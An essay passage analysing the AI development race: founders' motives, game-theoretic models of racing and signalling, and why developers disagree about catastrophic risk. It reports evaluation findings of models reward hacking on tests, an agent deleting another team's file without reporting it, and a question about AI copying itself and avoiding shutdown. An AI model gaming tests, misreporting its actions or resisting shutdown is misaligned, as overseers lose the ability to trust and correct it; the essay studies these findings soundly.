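Fear of Google's DeepMind soon became a reason to hurry. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to recruit the best people in the world and work with "a high sense of urgency".

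The founders then applied the same reasoning to each other. In 2017 Musk asked for majority ownership and control of a planned for-profit arm. Two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, replied that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AI dictatorship, which Musk feared Demis Hassabis might create, so it shouldn't adopt a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. Altman testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control such a system (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). Musk left the board in 2018.

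Five years later he started xAI. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way" (NBC San Diego, *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*). He also considered such AI inevitable and thought that spectators couldn't decide the outcome (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). His AI was supposed to be safer because it would be "maximally curious", on the theory that a superintelligence would find a world with humans more interesting than one without them. Nobody has shown that this design makes a system safer than its rivals.

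Some of this testimony is self-serving, since Musk and OpenAI were opponents in a lawsuit when they gave it. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk said yes when Savitt asked whether xAI had the safety risk that Musk attributed to for-profit AI companies. The 2015 and 2016 emails are better evidence of motive because they weren't written for a jury. Still, a founder who simply wants to win has an incentive to believe that he'd be the safest winner, and he may not be able to tell whether he is racing for safety or to win.

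Anthropic's seven founders, all former OpenAI colleagues, at first tried not to race. Singh's *Anthropic* recounts that they kept their chatbot Claude from the public because they feared starting an AI race, which OpenAI started anyway. Dario Amodei's account of the company's purpose differs from Tan's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread them, so that the whole industry becomes less dangerous than it would be without Anthropic. He says explicitly that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

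In Tan's terms, this is a plan to raise π_rival, the rival's chance of a safe outcome. If it worked, the saviour premium would shrink. At D = 5, raising π_rival from 0.6 to 0.75 lifts the trigger from 0 to 0.94. But Amodei also argues for preemption. He writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, which has the same form as Altman's remark about Google.

### Does a careful developer at the frontier help?

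Amodei argues in his defence that a careful company changes what other companies do. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own anecdote, but *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), which calls the strategy deeply flawed, also says that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

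The company has also paid for some of its caution. Amodei listed nine commercially costly decisions in October 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported. The most striking is that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but made them generally available only in June, after strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. A delayed release reduces misuse, but it doesn't by itself slow development, because the company can go on building the next model in the meantime. (In late 2026 Anthropic did delay the training of a model.)

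Under this strategy, a developer's influence depends on keeping up with its competitors. Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how the strategy affected Anthropic from the inside. Zarkesh joined the company in 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left in 2026. He writes that people who think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to do so. By his account, the company at first doubted whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing the frontier as desirable. He is only one former employee, and one who objects on grounds of conscience, but the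 change he describes is what the saviour premium would lead us to expect, and he attributes it to good intentions.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it no longer made sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also argues in its 2026 safety policy that a unilateral pause would leave the developers with the weakest protections in the lead, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The same article cites the research group GovAI's point that many companies had modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's. That is good evidence for the race to the top, but it also means that rivals may copy a weaker framework just as readily.

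The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. He concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that most of the proposed slowdown depends on the whole industry joining, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A month earlier, Amodei had written that developers must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Companies have a legal incentive to list every threat to their business in such a filing, so the document may overstate how firmly Anthropic is committed to recursive self-improvement.

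### Testing the defence in a model

A model can at least make precise the question of whether it helps to strengthen the more worried developer. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety. Getting safer can take more computing power as performance rises. A worried developer thinks that safety takes more computing power than a complacent one does, and each knows what the other believes.

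This belief directly increases the danger. In the model, spending on safety sets the odds of a safe outcome. If a developer thinks safety costs a quarter of what it really does, and spends enough to expect odds of 4 to 1 (an 80% chance), the actual odds are 1 to 1 (50%).

Jensen and colleagues then halve the price of computing power for one of the two developers to see which subsidy is safer. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster and the rival is complacent enough, it is safer to subsidise the worried developer. If the two differ only moderately in how worried they are, subsidising the worried one can be less safe than subsidising its rival, and is often less safe than subsidising neither.

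Some invented numbers show how both results are possible. Suppose the worried developer's system has an 80% chance of being safe, and help raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. The rival, now more likely to lose, may cut its spending on safety to catch up. The last column of the table shows how far the rival's chance of being safe would have to fall to cancel the benefit, if the worried developer's stays at 80%.

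| Rival's chance of being safe | Overall chance of safety before the help | Overall chance after, if the rival doesn't react | Fall in the rival's safety that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 76% | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 65% | 68% | 7.5 points |
| 20% | 50% | 56% | 15 points |

A worried developer has more reason to race when its rival is reckless, because beating that rival is worth a lot and the rival has less safety left to cut in response. If the rival is nearly as careful as the developer, winning gains little, and even a small cut in the rival's safety wipes out that gain.

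The result for very complacent rivals no longer holds if every developer's system can cause a disaster, whoever wins. Winning then doesn't remove the danger from the loser's system, so the worried developer's higher chance of coming first has no safety benefit of its own. If a worried developer is one that thinks a disaster would be worse, rather than one that thinks safety is harder to achieve, it is often better to subsidise the less worried developer. Competitive pressure affects that developer most, so giving it a lead lets it spend more on safety, while the worried one won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

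Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the game computationally for a selection of settings and accepting a claim if it held in every one. The claims are therefore not mathematically proven, and there could be exceptions between the settings they tested. The developers in the model also value safety only as far as a disaster would lose them the prize or harm them directly. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that cared purely about safety would behave differently.

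Very large advantages are a separate case, because a big enough subsidy lets any single developer, worried or not, get so far ahead of its rivals that it has room to make its system almost perfectly safe. This is the best theoretical support for wanting a careful company far in front, though it assumes that the prize is fixed and that the leader has no other reason to keep improving performance. Anthropic doesn't appear to have such a lead. CA23 expects it to have less than a month for alignment work when it matters, and Constantin reports that Anthropic itself described a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, as nearly matching Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

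The model fits founders less well than it fits investors or engineers choosing which existing company to help. A founder adds a competitor, and in the 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm spends a larger share on speed when more firms share the same resources. Musk helped to found OpenAI as a safer alternative to Google, and then xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Even if he was right both times that the new company was safer, the earlier ones stayed in the race and faced more competition.

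## Can a developer tell what its rivals believe?

In the mismatched pairs above, each developer knew its rival's estimate of the risk and could predict what the rival would do. Real developers have to guess their rivals' estimates from interviews, published policies and conduct. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, rational firms could race merely because they suspected that a rival would never stop.

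### How fear of a few racers spreads

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, use a model of two countries to show how far such suspicion can go. Each country decides whether to build new weapons. Building costs c and brings a small gain µ if the other side has not built. A country that doesn't build while the other does loses d, which is larger than anyone's c. One player's payoffs are:

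- Neither builds: 0
- It builds alone: µ − c
- Both build: −c
- Only the other builds: −d

Each player knows its own cost of arming, c, but not the other's. This cost can be psychological or political as well as financial, and a private benefit from arming lowers it. For an AI developer, fear of a catastrophe would raise c and a desire to win would lower it.

A player whose cost c is above µ is in an assurance game and prefers that nobody builds. A player whose c is below µ builds regardless of what the other does. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, µ is 5 and d is 125. Then 5% of players always build, and the other 95% prefer that nobody builds.

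A player that sees a probability q of the other building does better by building itself if its cost is below

(1 − q)µ + qd.

At q = 5% the cut-off is 11, so everyone with a cost below 11 builds, which is 11% of players. But each player can work this out, so q is really 11%, and the cut-off rises to 18. The share that builds then rises to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. The players reason through all these steps before anyone builds anything. If only 1% always build (µ = 1), the reasoning takes 14 steps instead of 8, and everyone still builds.

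Fear spreads to everyone, however rare the players that always build, if

F(c)d ≥ c for every possible c,

where F(c) is the share of players with a cost of c or less. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It requires enough players at each level of reluctance to frighten those who are slightly more reluctant. An even spread of costs always meets it. If 5% of players have costs below 5 and all the others have costs above 50, the spread stops at once, because nobody has a cost between 5 and 11. Restraint by the 95% is then stable, although a race by everyone is stable too.

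The same reasoning applies to the simple model's payoffs. Suppose each developer knows only that its rival's p is equally likely to be anywhere from 9.5% to 19.5%. The rival's p then has a 95% chance of being above the 10% threshold, yet both developers race whatever their own estimates. If the range is 9% to 29%, the chance is still 95%, but racing stops spreading once about 8% of possible developers race. A few sceptics therefore cause far more racing when other developers are just above the threshold than when they are very worried.

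The spiral also requires that neither player know the other's cost. In the first example, if both players know that one player's cost is above 11, that player can hold back, and so can every rival except the 5%. A worried company might therefore stop the spiral by making its own position unmistakable, even if it learns nothing about its rivals.

In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that a player that expects aggression becomes more aggressive itself when conflict does little damage and the first mover has a large advantage. Otherwise, it becomes more inclined to back down. The same would be true of a developer in an AI race if a second dangerous system added a lot to the risk from the first.

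### When talk is enough

Suppose the two players can exchange messages before they decide, but nothing holds them to what they say. Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can still work in this case, even though each player wants the other to hold back and so has a reason to sound peaceful.

In their equilibrium, players with the highest and lowest costs send a friendly message ("Dove"), and those in between send a threatening one ("Hawk"). Neither player builds if both send Hawk, and both build if they send different messages. If both send Dove, high-cost players hold back and low-cost players build.

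Each group prefers the message it sends. The most aggressive players say "Dove" because they want the other side to disarm. The most reluctant also say "Dove", but sincerely, because they want to avoid an arms race. The players in the middle care most about matching the other side's choice, so they say "Hawk", which settles what both will do. Because the middle players have identified themselves, the players who say "Dove" have either low or high costs of arming, and fear can't spread from one group to the other.

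Talk works better when fewer players always build. With the costs above and no talk, the chance that both sides hold back is zero. With talk, solving the paper's equations gives a chance of about 44% if 5% of players always build, 65% if 1% do, and 86% if 0.1% do. Even at 1%, a sincere dove that hears "Dove" faces a 15% chance that the other side will build, so "rare enough" is a demanding condition. The game also has worse equilibria, including one in which everyone ignores the messages and builds.

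Players at both ends of the range thus use friendly words. Baliga and Sjöström's examples include the 1935 naval accord with Britain, which Hitler signed without intending to respect it, and the 1963 test ban treaty, which both sides may have signed sincerely. The heads of the four biggest AI laboratories all said "Dove" when they endorsed a slowdown in September 2026. A worried developer would have endorsed it, but so would a sceptic that hoped its rivals would slow down first.

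Talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides know that each gains by racing. Two developers that both put the risk at 5%, for example, would learn nothing useful from each other's promises.

### Different reasons for the same race

Developers with very different beliefs can behave identically, so their conduct may be no better a guide to their beliefs than their words. The three developers in this table all race, and each values losing at −0.5 and disaster at −9.

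| Developer | p | Value of winning | Why it races | If evidence raised its p to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 5% | 1 | Racing alone is worth 0.50 | It would hold back if it trusted its rival |
| Eager to win | 20% | 9 | Racing alone is worth 5.40 | It would still race |
| Distrustful | 20% | 1 | It is 90% sure that its rival will race | It would still race unless its trust improved |

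An outsider who sees only the race can't tell the sceptical, eager and distrustful developers apart, and a remedy for one may not work on another. A frightening evaluation could change the sceptical developer's mind. The eager developer's threshold is 50%, so the same evaluation makes it more worried without changing what it does. The distrustful developer already accepts the danger and needs evidence about its rival instead.

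Restraint is also ambiguous evidence of what a company believes. A company may delay a model because it fears a catastrophe, because it is short of chips, or because its lawyers are worried about a much smaller risk.

### Who gains from sounding worried?

Companies also have reasons to misstate what they believe. A developer that exaggerates the danger may get rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public.

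David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former "AI czar", is the best-known critic of the worried companies. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He suggested in an interview that the fears were overblown and said, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

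Some people who want regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for thinking that AI needs no rules, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was ahead of its rivals, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Warning that a product might take over the world can also advertise it, because the warning implies that the product is powerful.

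The charge is plausible for particular proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act, one of the bills before Congress in December 2026, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. An established company could presumably bear the cost of such a licence more easily than a newcomer. But the burden would fall first on frontier companies, and none of the three main bills overrides stricter state laws, as an industry writing its own rules would probably want them to do.

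Regulatory capture explains much less about why people believe in the danger. Altman and Musk were writing about it privately in 2015 and 2016, before they had any product to protect. The median published AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad in 2023, and most of these researchers would gain nothing from a licensing law. Even Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, and a warning can be true even if the company that gives it profits from it.

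In the simple model, Sacks's challenge to slow down without conditions is a poor test of sincerity. Holding back alone is the worst outcome for a worried developer, so a sincere one would refuse, just as a cynical one would.

Companies have at least as much reason to understate the danger as to overstate it. Customers, investors and recruits may avoid a firm that expects its product to end in disaster, and someone suing the firm could use the chief executive's estimate to show that the firm knew of the risk. A vague answer such as "not zero" avoids most of these problems and also protects the speaker from looking foolish if something goes wrong.

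Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system, and liability could in principle help reveal what developers believe. A developer that thinks accidents are unlikely should expect to pay little under a strict liability rule, so it should object less than a worried one. This test works for ordinary accidents but works badly for catastrophes, because no one could sue after an extinction, and other catastrophes would cause far more damage than any company could pay for.

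Executives may also mislead others without lying, because having a side to take while reading evidence can change what people sincerely believe. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of people predicted what a judge had awarded in a $100,000 claim from a real road accident, then negotiated over the claim. Although everyone read the same case file and could earn a bonus for an accurate prediction, those playing the plaintiff predicted higher awards than those playing the defendant. When people learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards.

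AI executives have held their roles for years and have a lot at stake, so self-interest may have shaped what they sincerely believe about catastrophic risk. Even a perfect lie detector could not show how much of an executive's risk estimate comes from evidence and how much from self-interest.

### Stated worry and measured conduct

If stated estimates predicted conduct well, the companies with the most worried leaders would also be the most careful. Two sets of measurements from 2026 allow a rough comparison.

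Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published in July. They used evidence up to 3 June and scored on the American scale, on which an A is worth 4. Then in December the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which is public and includes a test of "reward hacking", meaning satisfying the scoring system without doing the task properly. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one example in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using and didn't report it.

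| Company | Leader's stated estimate | Safety index | Grade for existential safety | Runs in which its model cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 2.66 (C+) | D+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | "Very low" | 2.28 (C) | D+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | Above zero, no figure | 2.01 (C) | D | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| xAI | About 20% | 0.65 (F) | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

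xAI fits worst. Musk's estimate is close to Amodei's, but his company came seventh of nine in the index, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. OpenAI, whose chief executive calls the odds of extinction very low, came second in the index and had the lowest cheating rate. Mistral, a French developer whose leaders play down the danger according to the index, came last, so in its case words and conduct do agree.

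Musk may not mean what he says, or he may mean it and think that winning matters more. His engineers may not share his worry, or may be less skilled at preventing this kind of cheating. It isn't possible to tell from the figures which of these explanations is right.

Four companies are also too few to establish a general pattern. Only two of the leaders in the table have given a number. Even if all four could be ranked by how worried they are, that ranking would perfectly match an unrelated ranking of the companies by chance one time in 24.

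The cheating rates are also a poor measure of what a company's leader believes. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, 55 points more than Gemini 4 Neon. That gap is larger than the one between Grok 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.2, even though both Gemini models come from a company with the same leader and presumably the same p.

Results also vary with the test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites the evaluator METR's finding that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of how well agents resist malicious instructions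 hidden in the material they read. Faisal adds that Gray Swan's margins of error are wide and that it sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

The index covers many kinds of behaviour, but it partly measures openness. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, and xAI was among the four companies that didn't return the survey. A secretive company could be more careful than its grade suggests. The reviewers also attribute the scores of the three Chinese companies largely to the legal rules those companies operate under.

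The Future of Life Institute concludes that stated commitments are an "unreliable proxy" for safety practice, because the conduct of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their leaders' reassuring messages. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding, which seems right. But it is weak evidence of what developers believe, because a worried developer in an assurance game would also make its promise depend on competitors.

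### Which signals cost enough?

A developer's action is evidence that it takes catastrophic risk seriously if the same action would be a greater sacrifice for a sceptical developer than for a worried one. If the sacrifice would be equal for both, even a large one shows only that the company can bear it.

Suppose two developers are racing and one delays, cutting its chance of winning from 50% to 40%. It could just wait, or it could use the time for safety work that halves the risk from its own system. The table shows how each option changes the developer's own estimate of its expected payoff.

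| What the developer does | p = 20% | p = 5% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays without doing safety work | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| Delays and halves its own system's risk | +0.28 | −0.04 | −0.13 |

All three companies lose about the same amount from the plain delay, so rivals can infer almost nothing about p from it. The delay with safety work benefits the company at 20% even if nobody notices it, but the company at 5% loses from it and the one at 1% loses more. Rivals should therefore look at what a company does during a delay. Anthropic's delay of its Mythos-class models is informative because the company used the time to strengthen safeguards, though only against cyberattacks.

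A sceptic could still decide that the deception is worthwhile. If its delay persuades a worried rival to hold back, a developer that puts the risk at 5% can race alone and get 0.50 instead of the −0.21 it expects from a joint race. That gain of 0.71 far exceeds the 0.04 it loses by delaying. One modest sacrifice just before a negotiation should therefore persuade nobody, but years of sacrifices, including some made when rivals weren't watching, would be hard to fake.

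A developer may give up money for reasons unrelated to its beliefs about catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This is good evidence that the company will lose money for a principle, but a developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could hold the same principle. Compulsory steps are even weaker evidence of what a developer believes. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues, so a company that hires one now may only be obeying. Supporting a rule that would hurt the company more than its competitors is better evidence, because a company seeking regulatory capture would want a rule that hurts its competitors more.

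A developer could also post a bond that it forfeits if it races while its rival holds back. The bond costs nothing to a company that keeps its word. Anything above 0.50 would deter the sceptic at 5%, but the eager developer in the earlier table would need a bond above 5.40. A bond shows whether a company intends to keep its promise, whatever its reasons, which is more useful to a rival deciding whether to hold back than knowing the company's p. As with paying a sceptic to hold back, the problem is the size, since even a bond of 0.50 is half of what winning is worth.

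A developer's willingness to let outside evaluators see its training runs before any law requires it is better evidence of its intentions than its chief executive's p(doom), or estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. A developer that means to hold back loses some secrecy by letting evaluators in, while one that plans to speed up in private loses the whole advantage of secrecy.

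## Would sharing all the evidence make developers agree?

Evaluators who can see a developer's training runs can tell its rivals whether it is holding back. They can also gather evidence that every developer could use to revise its estimate of the danger. If developers disagree only because each has seen different evidence, pooling it should bring their estimates closer together. If they started from different assumptions or interpreted the same test result differently, pooling may not help and can even push their estimates further apart.

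### The agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must have the same estimate of a probability if three conditions hold. They must start with the same prior probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Their current estimates must also be common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other.

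Suppose two developers both start with a 5% estimate that a danger is real, and each privately runs its own safety test. An alarm is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, and an all-clear is five times as likely if it is not. The first developer gets an alarm and raises its estimate to about 21%, while the second gets an all-clear and lowers its estimate to about 1%. They then tell each other their new estimates, but not their test results. Each knows where the other started, so it can work out which result the other got. If the tests' errors are independent, the two results cancel out and both developers return to 5%.

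Private evidence alone could therefore produce a gap as wide as the one between the worried and sceptical developers in the earlier examples, and they could close it by each honestly reporting one number to the other. But agreeing on the risk wouldn't necessarily make them cooperate. With the payoffs used throughout, the first developer would have held back at 21% if it trusted its rival to do the same, but at 5% it would race even with that trust. The second has moved from deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma, so both would now sign a treaty that somebody else enforced.

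Bostrom and colleagues consider the theorem as a solution to the unilateralist's curse but doubt that it works in practice. People may not share a prior, and the obstacles that keep them from sharing data can also keep them from making their honest estimates common knowledge. The second problem is severe for rivals in a race. When a competitor says the risk is "very low", a developer has to work out whether this reflects a reassuring test, a different prior or a negotiating position, and only the test is evidence about the danger.

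If two developers have seen all the same evidence and still put the risk at 20% and 1%, they don't have a common prior and the theorem doesn't apply. They could agree to combine their estimates, but there is more than one way to do that. The ordinary average is 10.5%, just high enough for an assurance game. The geometric mean of the odds, which forecasters often use to combine estimates, gives 4.8%, and at that level the developers face a prisoner's dilemma.

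### One test result, two estimates

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply using odds. An estimate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and an estimate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.01. To update on new evidence, a developer multiplies its odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. If a test raises an alarm 60% of the time when the danger is real and 12% of the time when it isn't, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 5.

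The table shows what results of different strengths do to two developers that both read them in the same way.

| Likelihood ratio | Worried developer (20% before) | Sceptical developer (1% before) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 (reassuring) | 4.8%, prisoner's dilemma | 0.2%, deadlock | 4.6 points |
| 1 (uninformative) | 20%, assurance game | 1%, deadlock | 19 points |
| 5 | 56%, assurance game | 4.8%, prisoner's dilemma | 51 points |
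| 11 | 73%, assurance game | 10%, at the threshold | 63 points |
| 25 | 86%, assurance game | 20%, assurance game | 66 points |
| 396 | 99%, assurance game | 80%, assurance game | 19 points |

An alarm with a ratio of 5 improves the prospects for cooperation, even though it widens the gap between the two developers' estimates of p(doom) from 19 points to 51. The sceptic now prefers joint restraint to a joint race, and would accept an enforced treaty that it would have rejected before the test. It would still race if its rival held back, because it needs a ratio of 11 to reach the 10% threshold. Two independent alarms, with a combined ratio of 25, would raise its estimate to 20%, where the worried developer began.

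An equally strong reassuring result brings the developers within five percentage points of each other, but the worried one is then no longer in an assurance game. If both had started at 20%, they could have kept to joint restraint without enforcement, but after this result neither would. If the test is right, nothing is lost, because there is less danger to avoid. But this effect gives a worried developer a reason to publish alarming results and withhold reassuring ones.

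A sceptical developer that suspects a rival of publishing only alarms will discount the alarms it hears about. Even if there is no danger, ten independent runs of the same test have a 72% chance of producing at least one alarm. If the rival may have run the test ten times and published only an alarm, that alarm is about 1.4 times as likely if there is danger as if there is none, instead of 5 times. Sharing only some of the evidence can therefore be nearly useless, even when every published result is true.

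The sceptic may also think that the test is bad. If the sceptic believes that the alarm would sound 50% of the time even without any danger, the ratio is 60 to 50, or 1.2, and its estimate rises from 1% to 1.2%. Fourteen such alarms would raise the estimate above 10% if their errors were independent. But a flaw in the test would affect every run, so repeating it wouldn't persuade anyone who thought it was flawed.

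### Why more data may not help

Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016) that two people may disagree forever even if they see the same endless series of results and update perfectly. This can happen when they are unsure how often each kind of result occurs if the danger is real and if it isn't. If they knew this, they would eventually agree.

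Suppose, for example, that the long-run share of safety tests that raise an alarm could be 10%, 30% or 50%. The developers agree about how likely each rate is if the danger is real, but the sceptic thinks the tests are prone to false alarms.

| Long-run rate of alarms | If the danger is real (both developers) | If it is not (worried developer) | If it is not (sceptical developer) |
|---|---|---|---|
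| 10% | 10% | 80% | 30% |
| 30% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 20% |

Of the thousands of tests run so far, 30% have raised an alarm, and both developers are sure of that rate. The worried developer thinks a 30% rate is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so it raises its estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 20% to 56%. The sceptic thinks the rate is equally likely either way, so its estimate stays at 1%. Another million tests would confirm the 30% rate without changing either estimate.

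Developers can keep disagreeing even if they have very little doubt about how to read the results. Suppose both are almost certain that the rate will be 60% if the danger is real and 10% if it is not, and it turns out to be 30%. That result is surprising under either hypothesis, so each developer's conclusion depends on how much more likely it thinks 30% is under one than the other, and their answers can differ by a large factor. Acemoglu and his colleagues found that the disagreement vanishes along with the doubt only if large errors about the tests are improbable enough, as they are under a normal distribution. If large errors are rare but more likely than that, substantial disagreement can remain.

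Developers would do better to look for different kinds of evidence with unrelated flaws, or to agree in advance on what each possible result would mean, though that agreement is also hard to reach.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, a format in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change each side's mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results, including the 250-fold gap that Lohn discusses.

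Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, took part alongside 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, debated on a forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

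The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. The debate caused little of even this slight convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. By the thresholds of the simple model, only two of the 22 participants, one from each side, changed games. Their estimates fell from 4% to 2.4% and from 3% to 2%, which moved both from a prisoner's dilemma to deadlock.

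Aumann's theorem suggests that each participant should have treated the others' estimates as evidence, but few mentioned doing so. One sceptic did, writing "Doubling forecast in light of most people being above me", but their final forecast was still lower than their first.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each side could summarise most of the other's arguments. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' description of the concerned position left out that group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. It is reasonable to doubt an outcome that requires many unlikely steps, but the two sides disagreed about whether that outcome was survival or extinction.

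The sceptics also saw serious long-term risks from AI. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives miserable within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the median concerned participant. The groups differed mainly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. A developer with the sceptics' views could accept most warnings about AI and still see no reason to slow down work on its next model.

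Academics who take part in adversarial collaborations seldom give up their positions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey in which about 34% of respondents said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and about 41% said it was complicated.

### What would change their minds?

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. They started with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on 37 questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each question, they estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was.

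Rosenberg and colleagues rated the cruxes by two measures. The *value of information* is how far the answer would move one person's estimate, on average:

P(yes) × K(yes) + P(no) × K(no)

K is the size of the move in each case. If the estimate goes from p to q,

K = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

In one example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. For her, learning the answer to this question has about 2% of the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

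A question's *value of discrimination* is how much closer two people's estimates would be, on average, after they learned its answer. It is negative if the answer would move their estimates further apart.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Counting two versions of the question, it was best or tied for best for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. By value of information, it ranked fourth for the concerned group and eighth for the sceptics, though with 11 people in each group, much of the ranking could be due to chance.

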